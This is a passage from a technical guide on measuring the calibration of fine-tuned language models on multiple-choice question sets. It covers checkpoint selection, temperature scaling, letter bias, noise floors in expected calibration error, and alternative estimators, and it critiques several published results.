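In the second, they trained on 80% of the training questions and kept 20% for validation, or about 3,966 and 991 questions for OpenBookQA. The validation set let them choose a checkpoint and fit a temperature, but the model had fewer questions to learn from. The accuracy of plain fine-tuning fell from 78.7% to 77.7% on OpenBookQA and from 66.3% to 64.9% on ARC-Challenge, though it rose slightly on ARC-Easy.

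OpenBookQA and ARC publish answers for both their validation and test questions, so researchers can make decisions on the validation questions and report the score on the test questions without holding out any training data. But many published ID scores come from the validation questions. A researcher who wants a comparable score should use the 80/20 split for decisions, then score the finished model on both public sets.

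Test data leaks into a study whenever a test score influences a decision. Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 78% and make their mistakes independently. On a 500-question test, the best of the ten would score about 81% on average, so a researcher who picked it by its test score would overstate its accuracy by about three points. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so picking the best of them inflates the score by less. Yang and colleagues mark the step with the highest test accuracy in their graphs, but note that nobody could use it to decide when to stop training in practice. Even a fixed number of steps is safe only if the researcher chose it before seeing any test scores.

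A search over training settings can leak in the same way. In a supplementary analysis, Lin and colleagues searched for better learning rates and weight decay. The OpenBookQA scores they report after the search are identical to those of one candidate the search returned. If the search used these scores to choose between candidates, some of the rise in accuracy from 81.6% to 82.8% is probably luck. This problem doesn't affect their main results, which use fixed settings. Scoring the chosen model once on questions not used in the search would show how much of the gain is real.

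### When to stop training

Yang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 10,000 steps. They reported the model at step 5,000 when they had no validation set, and the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy when they used the 80/20 split. The table compares the two setups for plain fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, in percent.

| Test set | Accuracy, step 5,000 | Accuracy, best validation accuracy | ECE, step 5,000 | ECE, best validation accuracy |
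|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 78.7 | 77.7 | 16.1 | 9.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 76.7 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9 | 68.0 | 22.2 | 12.2 |
| Health | 48.3 | 47.7 | 34.2 | 23.2 |
| Computer science | 42.0 | 43.5 | 34.2 | 22.0 |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 44.4 | 38.4 | 20.7 |
| Law | 37.4 | 37.4 | 35.2 | 28.4 |

Using the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy instead of the one at step 5,000 hardly changed accuracy on most sets, but it lowered ECE by 6 to 18 points. At step 5,000, Monte Carlo dropout lowered the OpenBookQA ECE by only 1.1 points, and an ensemble of three separately trained models lowered it by 2.8. Only full Laplace-LoRA, which lowered it by 9.7, did more than the change of checkpoint. On all six shifted sets, the single model with the best validation accuracy was better calibrated than the three-model ensemble at step 5,000.

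The columns differ in stopping rule, but the second model also trained on fewer questions. A smaller training set means more repetition, which should make overconfidence worse, so the improvement probably comes from the choice of checkpoint.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy doesn't always improve calibration. On BoolQ, ECE was 4.0 at step 5,000 and 7.4 at the checkpoint chosen this way. On the medium-sized version of WinoGrande, ECE rose from 23.0 to 24.9 and NLL from 1.51 to 2.43. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, and it is also noisy. With 991 validation questions and an accuracy of 78%, its standard error is 1.3 points, so the choice between checkpoints that differ by less than a point is close to random.

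Validation NLL is usually a better criterion than validation accuracy for choosing a checkpoint if calibration matters. Suppose two checkpoints both answer 80% of the validation questions correctly, one always with a confidence of 0.85 and the other with 0.97, and both split the remaining probability evenly among the other three options. They have the same accuracy, but their NLLs are 0.73 and 0.95, so choosing the lower NLL selects the less overconfident checkpoint.

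This rule can also stop too early, while accuracy is still rising, because NLL penalises overconfidence that temperature scaling could remove. A researcher who plans to use temperature scaling should fit a temperature for each checkpoint on the validation questions and compare the NLLs after scaling. If the best checkpoint is the first or last one saved, the saved checkpoints probably covered too narrow a range.

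Every method in a comparison has to use the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. Lin and colleagues say they chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation NLL for all methods, but almost all their ID figures for plain fine-tuning match those that Yang and colleagues obtained by choosing on validation accuracy. In their comparison under shift, the figures for plain fine-tuning match the model at step 5,000, while those for temperature scaling match the model with the best validation accuracy. As a result, temperature scaling seems to halve the ECE on health questions, from 34.2 to 17.4, but with the same checkpoint for both, the ECE falls from 23.2 to 17.4. For Laplace-LoRA, the accuracies on the shifted sets match one checkpoint and the ECEs match the other.

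A step count alone also doesn't show how much a model has trained. Training for 5,000 steps takes about 18 passes through ARC-Challenge but only about 4 through OpenBookQA. The learning rate matters too, and its value at a given step depends on the planned length of the run. Yang and colleagues lowered it linearly, so if the schedule covered all 10,000 steps, it was at half its starting value at step 5,000. In a run planned for 5,000 steps, it would have reached zero by then. A paper should therefore give the number of passes and the learning-rate schedule as well as the steps.

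### Reading probabilities from the model

The usual method keeps only the scores for the option letters, but the model also assigns some probability to every other token in its vocabulary. Suppose it assigns 0.50 to A, 0.20 to B, 0.05 each to C and D, and 0.20 to all other tokens combined. Its confidence in A is 0.50 over the whole vocabulary and 0.625 over the four letters. The model's answer is A either way, but if A is correct, the NLL on this question is 0.69 with a confidence of 0.50 and 0.47 with a confidence of 0.625.

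After fine-tuning on letters, almost all the probability should be on the letters, so the choice makes little difference. It can matter a lot for a base model or a model whose training went wrong. The total probability on the letters is worth recording for every question, because a low total often means that the program is looking up the wrong tokens. Many vocabularies contain one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it.

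Lin and colleagues describe a different method, which scores the text of each option instead of its letter. The score is the geometric mean of the option's token probabilities, and dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives the option probabilities. Using the geometric mean instead of the product can change the answer. For example, a question might have one option with a single token of probability 0.3 and another with four tokens of probabilities 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The products are 0.3 and 0.036, so the short option scores higher, with confidence 0.89. The geometric means are 0.3 and 0.44, so the long option scores higher, with confidence 0.59.

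Taking the mean also flattens the probabilities. If every option has five tokens, taking the mean is equivalent to applying a temperature of 5 to the products. ECE values from letters and from option texts are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. The baseline figures that Lin and colleagues share with Yang and colleagues come from letters, so their tables may combine the two methods.

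### Prompts and unusual questions

The prompt should have the same wording in training and on every test set. Otherwise a drop in accuracy on law could come partly from the new layout. Yang and colleagues publish their template, but it puts the second choice under B, C and D, presumably because of a typo. Anyone who copied it would give the model three identical options. Printing and reading a few complete prompts from each test set catches this kind of mistake.

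A researcher should count how many prompts in each question set exceed the token limit. Yang and colleagues set a maximum of 300 tokens for fine-tuning, and some professional law questions are probably longer. If a program applies the same limit in testing by cutting off the end of the prompt, it removes some of the options and the word "Answer:". Lin and colleagues allow 1,024 tokens and shorten the background text first, so the question and its options stay complete.

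Programs usually process questions in batches and fill up the shorter prompts with meaningless padding tokens. If the padding comes after the prompt, the program has to read the scores that follow the last real token instead of those in the last position. To check this, the researcher can run about twenty questions one at a time and then in a batch. The probabilities should be the same apart from small rounding differences.

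Yang and colleagues removed the few ARC questions that don't have four options. The ARC-Challenge validation set has three questions with three options and one with five, which leaves 295 of 299. ARC-Easy has one question with three options and two with five, which leaves 567 of 570. Lin and colleagues kept all the questions and computed probabilities over the options each one has. The choice changes accuracy by less than a percentage point here, but keeping the questions avoids having to explain why the totals differ from the published ones.

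### Preferences for letters and positions

On multiple-choice questions, a model may favour a letter or a position regardless of the option's content. In 2023, Chujie Zheng and colleagues found that moving all the correct answers to the same position changes accuracy, and traced most of the effect to a preference for certain letter tokens.

Fine-tuning doesn't seem to remove the sensitivity to the order of the options. In the rotated-options test described in the previous section, both tuned models from Saeed and colleagues were slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than on ordinary held-out questions, though the rotated set was small. That test doesn't show whether the letters or the positions are responsible. Relabelling the options D, C, B, A without moving them would help to separate the two effects.

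A simple first check is to compare how often the model chooses each letter with how often that letter is correct. If B is correct for 25% of the questions and the model chooses it for 45%, the model is probably biased towards B. This bias matters in a shift test because the model may default to one letter when it can't answer a question, and its confidence would then partly measure the bias.

Averaging over option orders reduces the problem. There are 24 ways to order four options, but four rotations are enough to put each option under each letter once. The researcher then averages each option's four probabilities. If "copper" gets 0.70 under A, 0.50 under B and 0.40 under both C and D, its average is 0.50. A model with no information about the answer that always puts 0.55 on A and 0.15 on each of the other letters gets the correct 0.25 for every option.

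The averaging takes four times as many model runs. It also tends to lower confidence, which can reduce ECE by itself, so a comparison is fair only if every method uses it or none does. Options such as "both A and B" must stay in place because moving them changes their meaning.

### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling adds one positive number, the temperature $T$, to the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

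A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and one below 1 raises it.

The researcher first runs the finished model on the validation questions and saves the scores. A program then tries different values of the temperature $T$ and keeps the one with the lowest validation NLL. This takes seconds because the model doesn't have to run again. The researcher then applies the same temperature to the ID test questions and every shifted set.

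For example, a model might give the four options scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1 on each of ten validation questions. The first option is correct six times, the second twice, and the third and fourth once each.

| Temperature | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 21 | 1.211 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 5 | 1.095 |
| 1.7 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.090 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 5 | 1.096 |
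| 3 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 16 | 1.144 |

The best temperature is about 1.7, which brings the confidence down to 0.61, close to the accuracy of 0.60.

Now suppose the model gives the same scores on ten law questions, but the first option is correct only four times and each of the others twice. With a temperature of 1.7, its confidence is still 0.61 but its accuracy is 0.40, so its ECE is 21%. Matching confidence to accuracy on these questions would require a temperature of about 4.1. The ID temperature works on other questions only if a given gap between the scores means roughly the same chance of being right. On unfamiliar questions it often means a lower chance, and the validation questions contain no sign of this. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling still lowered ECE on all six shifted sets, but ECE remained at least 16% on each MMLU subject.

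It helps to save the fitted temperature of every run. In Yang and colleagues' results, the spread in ECE across seeds on health questions was 0.7 points without temperature scaling and 6.0 with it, which suggests that the fitted temperatures differed considerably between runs. A fitted temperature at the edge of the search range is another warning sign.

### Nothing may be fitted on a shifted set

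The shifted sets represent questions that the developer didn't have when preparing the model. Fitting a temperature of 4.1 on the law questions would improve the law score, but that score would no longer measure how the model behaves on questions it wasn't prepared for. The rule against tuning on the shifted sets also covers the checkpoint, the prompt, the number of option orders and every setting of the method. If researchers try three prompts and keep the one that works best on MMLU, they have used MMLU as a validation set.

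Fitting a temperature on labelled law questions can still be sensible, but it tests adaptation to law, so the score needs to come from law questions not used in the fitting and have its own column in the results.

Researchers can tune on the ID validation questions, but ECE alone is a bad target. In Lin and colleagues' search on ARC-Challenge, the candidate with the lowest ECE, 4.4, had an accuracy of only 60.1%. Another candidate had an ECE of 6.1 but an accuracy of 69.6%. Its NLL was also lower, and therefore better, at 0.86 compared with 1.00.

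Baselines need to be tuned as carefully as the new method. In the BLoB experiments, Wang and colleagues used shared settings for every dataset and no validation set. Laplace-LoRA failed to train properly on ARC-Challenge with these settings, so they gave it a separate learning rate, dropout rate and stopping point for that dataset, and disclosed that this was an advantage. On ARC-Easy they kept the shared settings, and Laplace-LoRA had an accuracy of 80.1% and an ECE of 33.3. Yang and colleagues had obtained an accuracy of 85.1% and an ECE of 5.4 with the same method and base model.

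The ECE of 33.3 was a sign of trouble. Overconfidence can add at most the error rate to ECE, and the error rate was 20%, so at least 13 points came from underconfidence. When a well-known baseline does this badly, the researcher should look for a mistake or an unsuitable setting before comparing anything with it.

### What to save

The most useful record is a file with one row per question, giving the question's identifier and test set, the correct option, the order of the options, and the raw score and probability of every option. The researcher should also save the random seed, the checkpoint, the temperature, the full prompt, and the exact versions of the code, the model and the datasets. For a few thousand questions this takes little space, and anyone can later recompute ECE with other bins, drop questions with wrong answer keys or compare two methods question by question.

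Such a file also settles doubts about printed results. The BLoB paper's ID table gives OpenBookQA ECEs of 13.26 for plain fine-tuning with weight decay and 15.34 for the ensemble, but its table of shifted sets gives the reverse. Wang and colleagues evidently swapped the two rows in one of the tables, but the paper alone doesn't show which. Yang and colleagues' table of shifted sets lists the ensemble's scores on the small version of WinoGrande (68.0% accuracy, an ECE of 24.7 and an NLL of 2.46) as its OpenBookQA scores. Their ID table gives its OpenBookQA scores as 79.3%, 13.3 and 0.87.

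Before computing any score, the researcher should check that the file has exactly one row for every question in the published set. A missing row may mean the program skipped an incomplete last batch, as several published tests seem to have done, and a duplicate may mean it repeated questions to fill that batch. The results table should include the number of rows next to each score.

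## Estimating calibration from a few hundred questions

Computing ECE takes a few lines of code if the model's confidence on every question has been saved. But on a small test set, much of the result can be noise, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score.

Suppose a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.7, and each answer has a 70% chance of being correct. The model will get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. If it gets six or eight right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.1. Over many such sets of ten, the average size of the gap is about 0.11. ECE ignores the direction of a gap, so a bin with too many correct answers doesn't cancel out a bin with too few, and the gaps add up.

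In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of an image classifier. They drew a million samples of 200 answers each and measured calibration error using 15 bins of equal width. The measured error was systematically large, even though the true error was zero.

### The noise floor

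The noise floor is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show on average. To estimate it, let $n$ be the number of questions, $w$ the share of them in a bin, and $p$ the bin's true accuracy. The bin holds $wn$ answers, so its observed accuracy has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{wn}}.$$

If the observed accuracy is roughly normally distributed around the confidence, the average absolute gap is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times this standard deviation. ECE multiplies each gap by $w$ and adds them up, which gives

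$$\text{floor} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \sum_{b} \sqrt{\frac{w_b\, p_b (1-p_b)}{n}}.$$

Most papers that use the tiers compute ECE with 15 equal-width bins. On four-option questions, the confidence is at least 0.25, which falls in the fourth bin, so only 12 bins can contain answers. If each of the 12 holds the same number of answers and has an accuracy near its midpoint, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ averages about 0.42 and the floor is about $1.17/\sqrt{n}$.

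| Test set | Questions | Noise floor (ECE, %) |
|---|---|---|
| College chemistry or physics, as apparently scored | 96 | 12.0 |
| Engineering | 145 | 9.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, validation questions | 299 | 6.8 |
| OpenBookQA, validation questions | 500 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, test questions | 1,172 | 3.4 |
| Law | 1,763 | 2.8 |

Halving the floor takes four times as many questions. ARC-Challenge has almost four times as many test questions as validation questions, so scoring the test questions instead would nearly halve the floor and require only more computing time.

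The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that each bin holds enough of them for the normal approximation to be accurate. With 96 questions, each bin holds only eight answers, but the approximation is still good. For eight answers at a confidence of 0.5, the exact average gap is 13.7 points, compared with 14.1 from the formula.

The least realistic assumption is that answers fill the bins evenly. This implies an accuracy of about 60%, and confident models have a lower floor for two reasons. The correctness of their answers varies less by chance, since $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.50 at an accuracy of 0.5 but only 0.17 at 0.97. They also put most of their answers into a few bins, so each of those bins averages over more answers. If 65% of 500 answers are in the top bin and the rest are spread evenly over the other 11, the accuracy is about 83% and the floor is 3.6 points. If all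 500 are in the top bin, the floor is 0.6 points.

### Some published scores are close to the floor

The next table compares the evenly filled floor with the ECEs that Samplawski and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B, using 15 bins. They trained all the models on OpenBookQA. "Plain fine-tuning" refers to their version without weight decay.

| Test set | Noise floor, bins evenly filled | Plain fine-tuning | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB |
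|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5 | 13.9 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 5 | 17.4 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 13.8 |
| College chemistry | 12 | 22.6 | 10.8 | 15.4 |
| College physics | 12 | 29.4 | 13.9 | 22.7 |

BLoB's 2.8 on OpenBookQA is compatible with perfect calibration, since a calibrated model of similar accuracy might get 3.6. On chemistry, BLoB got 43% of the questions right. A calibrated model with that accuracy would be less confident, and if its answers were spread over the seven lowest bins, it would have a floor of about 10 points and would occasionally score 15 by chance.

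BLoB's ECE rises by 12.6 points from OpenBookQA to chemistry, but a perfectly calibrated model's measured ECE would also rise by six or seven points, because the chemistry set is smaller and harder. About half of the apparent deterioration could therefore be noise. Plain fine-tuning is clearly miscalibrated on every set, and also on law in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where its ECE is 35.2 and a perfectly calibrated model's would be about three.

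Samplawski and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, which got about 92% of the OpenBookQA questions right. Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 1.9, BLoB 2.2 and ScalaBL 2.4, while a calibrated model of that accuracy might score about 2.5. We can't tell from these figures which of the three methods is best calibrated. Averaging over eight training runs doesn't help, because each run's ECE is biased upward and measured on the same questions.

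### The floor can't simply be subtracted

Subtracting the noise floor from a measured ECE does not give the real error, because noise and real error don't simply add. If a model is overconfident by 20 points in a bin, chance will make the observed gap sometimes 15 points and sometimes 25, and these average out to 20. Chance inflates the score only when it is large enough to reverse the direction of a gap.

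The table shows the expected ECE of a model that is overconfident by the same amount in each of 12 bins, assuming that every bin has the same number of questions and the same chance variation.

| True overconfidence (points) | Expected ECE, 96 questions | Expected ECE, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 10.4 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 21.3 | 20.0 |

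With 96 questions, a model that is overconfident by five points gets almost the same expected calibration error (ECE) as a perfectly calibrated one. When a model is overconfident by 20 points, noise adds only about one point to its ECE, so subtracting 12 would greatly understate the error. A high ECE on a small set is therefore fairly trustworthy, but when the ECE is moderate, the true error could be almost anywhere from zero to nearly the measured value.

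Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed answers, needs care here because each new sample adds chance variation to gaps that already contain some. For a perfectly calibrated model with a floor of 12 points, the bootstrapped ECEs would average about 16.

### How the choice of bins changes ECE

Using fewer bins lowers the noise floor because each bin contains more answers. For the evenly spread model above, the floor changes as follows.

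| Occupied bins | Floor, 96 questions | Floor, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 5.2 |

But wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives 40 answers at a confidence of 0.7, of which 34 are correct, and 40 at 0.9, of which 30 are correct. It is underconfident by 15 percentage points on the first group and overconfident by 15 on the second. Its ECE is 15% if the groups are in separate bins, but zero if they share a bin, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.8.

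*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only lower the measured calibration error, and that for any choice of bins there are cases where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. In an experiment with 25,000 ImageNet photographs, a classifier's calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins suggested it was at least twice that. With a few hundred questions, noise alone could cause a similar rise.

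*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls the error from grouping answers into bins "binning bias" and the error from having too few answers "statistical bias". In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that minimises total bias grows with the sample size. It also depends on the model's true calibration, which is what the researcher is trying to measure.

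Bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of answers. Equal-width bins work badly for fine-tuned models, because a model with an average confidence of 95% puts most of its answers into the bin from 93.3% to 100%. Overconfidence and underconfidence within that bin cancel out. Equal-count bins split this crowded region into several parts, and Roelofs and colleagues found that such bins gave less biased estimates. Cancellation in wide bins may explain why EDL overtook EUA-Cal on SciQ when Xie and colleagues changed from equal-count to equal-width bins.

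Fixed bin edges also mean that a small change in confidence can cause a large change in ECE. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 0.79 confidence, with an accuracy of 0.7, and 50 at 0.81, with an accuracy of 0.9. One of the edges of the 15 bins is at 0.8, so the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 9%. If every confidence rises by 0.011, both groups land in the same bin, where their errors mostly cancel, and the ECE falls to about 1%. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) examines these jumps. They tend to be small on a large set with many different confidences, but with eight answers per bin, a few answers crossing an edge can visibly change the score.

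### Subtracting the bias

A squared gap is easier to correct than an absolute one. In a bin with $n_b$ answers, the squared gap between accuracy and confidence is on average the true squared gap plus $p(1-p)/n_b$. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, estimates this excess from the bin's observed accuracy and subtracts it:

$$\sum_b w_b \left[(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_b\,(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

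Suppose a model's confidence is 0.7 in a bin where half its answers are right. The squared gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.040. With eight answers in the bin, the correction is 0.25/7, or 0.036, which leaves 0.004. With 80 answers, the correction is 0.003, which leaves 0.037. The same observed gap gives a much smaller corrected estimate when the bin has few answers.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of questions needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only in proportion to its square root with it. After correction, the errors in different bins can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. The proof treats all answers in a bin as having the same confidence, so the correction doesn't recover calibration errors that cancel inside a bin.

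The correction removes the estimate's average upward bias but not its random variation. For a calibrated model with 96 answers in 12 bins, the debiased estimate averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.010. Since the estimate is a squared error, a result one standard deviation above zero corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. With 500 answers, a result one standard deviation above zero corresponds to a gap of about 4 points.

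The estimate can also be negative, and researchers then usually report zero. The correction can't be computed for a bin with a single answer. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) leaves such bins out and builds an interval around a slightly different corrected estimate, but the interval relies on an approximation that holds for large samples.

The square root of the debiased estimate is a root-mean-square gap, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. It is therefore not comparable with published ECEs. Kumar and colleagues also propose a correction for ordinary ECE that worked well in their experiments, but they call it a heuristic and have no guarantee for it. A small debiased value doesn't prove calibration. *T-Cal* (2022), which tests whether the calibration errors of image classifiers are statistically significant, found no clear relation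 between debiased values and test results.

### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins with a rule they call a monotonic sweep. The researcher sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into two bins with equal numbers of answers, then three, then four, until accuracy falls from one bin to the bin with the next-highest confidence. The researcher then computes the calibration error using the previous number of bins.

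For example, a model might get 45 of 96 questions right. With two bins, 19 of the 48 less confident answers and 26 of the 48 more confident ones are correct, so accuracy rises with confidence. With three bins of 32, the model gets 13, 12 and 20 right, from least to most confident. Accuracy falls slightly between the first and second bins, so the sweep uses two bins.

The rule assumes that more confident answers are at least as likely to be correct as less confident ones, and that any dip in accuracy comes from chance. Roelofs and colleagues justify this for test data from the same distribution as the training data, and explicitly assume that any shift is negligible. This is a serious limitation for the large-shift tier, where a model might be most confident on a type of law question that it always gets wrong. The dip would then be real, and merging bins would hide it.

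The sweep also stops early on small question sets. When confidence is unrelated to accuracy, as it nearly is for Llama-2-7B on college physics, about half of sweeps would stop at a single bin, where the score is only the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

In simulations based on image classifiers, both the sweep and a debiased estimator were less biased than ordinary binned ECE. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models and the sweep for miscalibrated ones. Using both is reasonable, because nobody knows beforehand whether their model is calibrated. Roelofs and colleagues also used each score to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten models. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for seven models when they used the sweep, and for three when they used ordinary ECE.

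### Smoothing instead of binning

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace bins with a moving average. For each answer, the researcher subtracts the confidence from 1 if the answer is correct and from 0 if it is wrong. A bell-shaped curve then spreads each of these differences over nearby confidences, and the score is the total absolute size of the smoothed result:

$$\int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (o_i - c_i)\,K_\sigma(t, c_i)\right| dt$$

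Here $c_i$ is the confidence, $o_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that range. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, the program searches for the width that equals the resulting score, so a score of 0.06 comes from a curve of width 0.06. The researcher therefore has no setting to choose, and small changes in confidence no longer make the score jump.

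Smoothing reduces the noise floor but doesn't remove it. For the model with evenly spread confidences, a calculation like the one for bins gives a floor of about 6 points with 96 questions and 4 with 500. Smoothing also lets opposite errors cancel when they are close together compared with the width of the curve, so smoothed and binned scores aren't directly comparable.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies smoothing to language models, plotting accuracy against confidence with a fixed smoothing width of 0.05 instead of an automatically chosen one. A fixed width makes plots easier to compare, but with 96 questions, each point averages over very few answers. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that such plots don't show how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones.

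Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, note that both bins and smoothing require a trade-off between precision and detail. They instead sort the answers by confidence and keep a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence, divided by $n$. The total falls steadily where the model is overconfident and stays flat where it is well calibrated. Its greatest distance from zero can serve as a score. A calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would score about 5 points on average with 96 questions and 2 with 500. A model that is overconfident by ten points everywhere scores about 10, so the method is well suited to detecting the uniform overconfidence that fine-tuning tends to produce.

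### Checking the error on held-out answers

Binned ECE uses the same answers to estimate how accurate the model is at each confidence level and to measure how far its confidence is from that estimate. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps.

They divide the test answers into five parts and fit a correction to the model's confidences on four of them. On the fifth, they use only the direction of the correction. If it lowers a confidence, they record the confidence minus the outcome, and if it raises a confidence, they record the outcome minus the confidence. They repeat this with each part held out in turn and average all the recorded values.

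The expected score is zero for a calibrated model, because the directions are chosen without using the answers they are scored on. If the model is miscalibrated, choosing wrong directions can only reduce the expected score. The method therefore tends to underestimate calibration error, whereas binned ECE tends to overestimate it. If the correction lowers every confidence, the score equals average confidence minus accuracy.

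Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 two-class models with simulated outcomes, so that the true error was known. Most estimators that reused the same answers overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. Even so, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins did not differ significantly in accuracy from the standard V-ECE. Estimators of its kind were also better at ranking models by calibration error, perhaps because similar models share a similar bias.

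These results come from models trained on tabular data, and the smallest test set had 915 examples, more than nine times as many as college chemistry. The comparison by Roelofs and colleagues used image classifiers. Neither shows which estimator works best for a fine-tuned language model with 96 answers, most of them at very high or very low confidence. Running the same kind of simulation with confidences saved from such a model would take little compute.

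### Simulating the floor from the model's own confidences

The formula for the noise floor needs an assumption about how the answers are spread over the bins, but a simulation can use their actual confidences. The researcher keeps each confidence and replaces the real outcome with a random one that has that probability of being correct, so an answer at 0.8 counts as correct in about 80% of the simulations. The researcher then computes ECE as for the real answers and repeats the process at least 1,000 times.

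The average of these scores is the noise floor, the ECE expected by chance from a calibrated model with the same confidences. If the measured ECE is higher than 95% of the scores, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses the same idea to draw bands on calibration plots, showing how far a calibrated forecast could fall from the ideal line by chance.

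The simulation works with any score, any bins and any number of options, and needs no normal approximation. It assumes that the answers are independent. If several questions share a passage, one misreading can make the model miss all of them, and the real noise is then larger than the simulated noise.

The simulated floor depends on the set of confidences used to compute it. An overconfident model has a low floor, because its confidences imply that it rarely makes mistakes. Two methods tested on the same questions can therefore have different floors. A result below the 95% threshold only means that the test didn't detect miscalibration, and at $n$ = 96 it could miss calibration errors of about ten points.

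### What NLL and the Brier score add

NLL and the Brier score are averages over individual questions and don't use bins. They still vary by chance, but a small test set doesn't bias them upwards. However, they combine calibration with discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong.

The version of the Brier score that uses only the confidence and whether the answer was correct splits neatly into three parts. If all the answers in a group have the same confidence, and $a$ is the overall accuracy, then

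$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(\text{acc}_b - a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Applied to the three imaginary models with 60% accuracy from the beginning, this gives:

| Model | Calibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers at 0.9 (3 correct), five at 0.6 (3 correct) | 0.045 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.285 |
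| Ten answers at 0.6 (6 correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Five answers at 0.8 (4 correct), five at 0.4 (2 correct) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.200 |

Miscalibration raises the score and discrimination lowers it. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) splits similarly, but with logarithmic measures of distance and uncertainty. The first model's NLL, computed from confidence and correctness alone, is 0.829, of which 0.156 comes from miscalibration. The third model's NLL, computed the same way, is 0.587. This is 0.086 lower than the second model's because the third has better discrimination.

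Estimating the parts from real data reintroduces the bias. A calibrated model with 96 answers in 12 bins would appear to have a calibration part of about 0.024, and its discrimination part would be too large by nearly the same amount. The total isn't affected.

With few questions, a safer way to separate the parts is to measure how much a single temperature could improve the score. The researcher fits the temperature on four fifths of the test answers, applies it to the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. The fall in NLL is a cautious estimate of the calibration part. In the earlier example of ten law questions, changing the temperature from 1.7 to 4.1 lowers NLL from 1.44 to 1.34, so about 0.10 of the loss comes from miscalibration that a temperature can fix. Fitting on a shifted set is allowed here because it is used only to diagnose the error, and the reported scores must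 still come from the unchanged model.

### A few confident mistakes dominate NLL

Samplawski and colleagues report results for Llama-2-7B trained and tested on ARC-Challenge. With plain fine-tuning and no weight decay, the model had an accuracy of 70.2% and an NLL of 2.71, about twice that of uniform guessing. Its average confidence was about 98%, so its correct answers can have added very little to the loss. Nearly all of the loss came from the 30% of answers that were wrong. These had an average loss of about 9, which means the model typically gave the correct option a probability of roughly 1 in 9,000.

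On a small set, a single question can change the result. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9999 and splits the rest evenly among three other options, that question has an NLL of 10.3 and adds 0.11 to the average over 96 questions. On college chemistry with Qwen2.5-7B, ScalaBL's NLL of 1.26 was only 0.06 lower than BLoB's 1.32, a lead that one such mistake could create or reverse.

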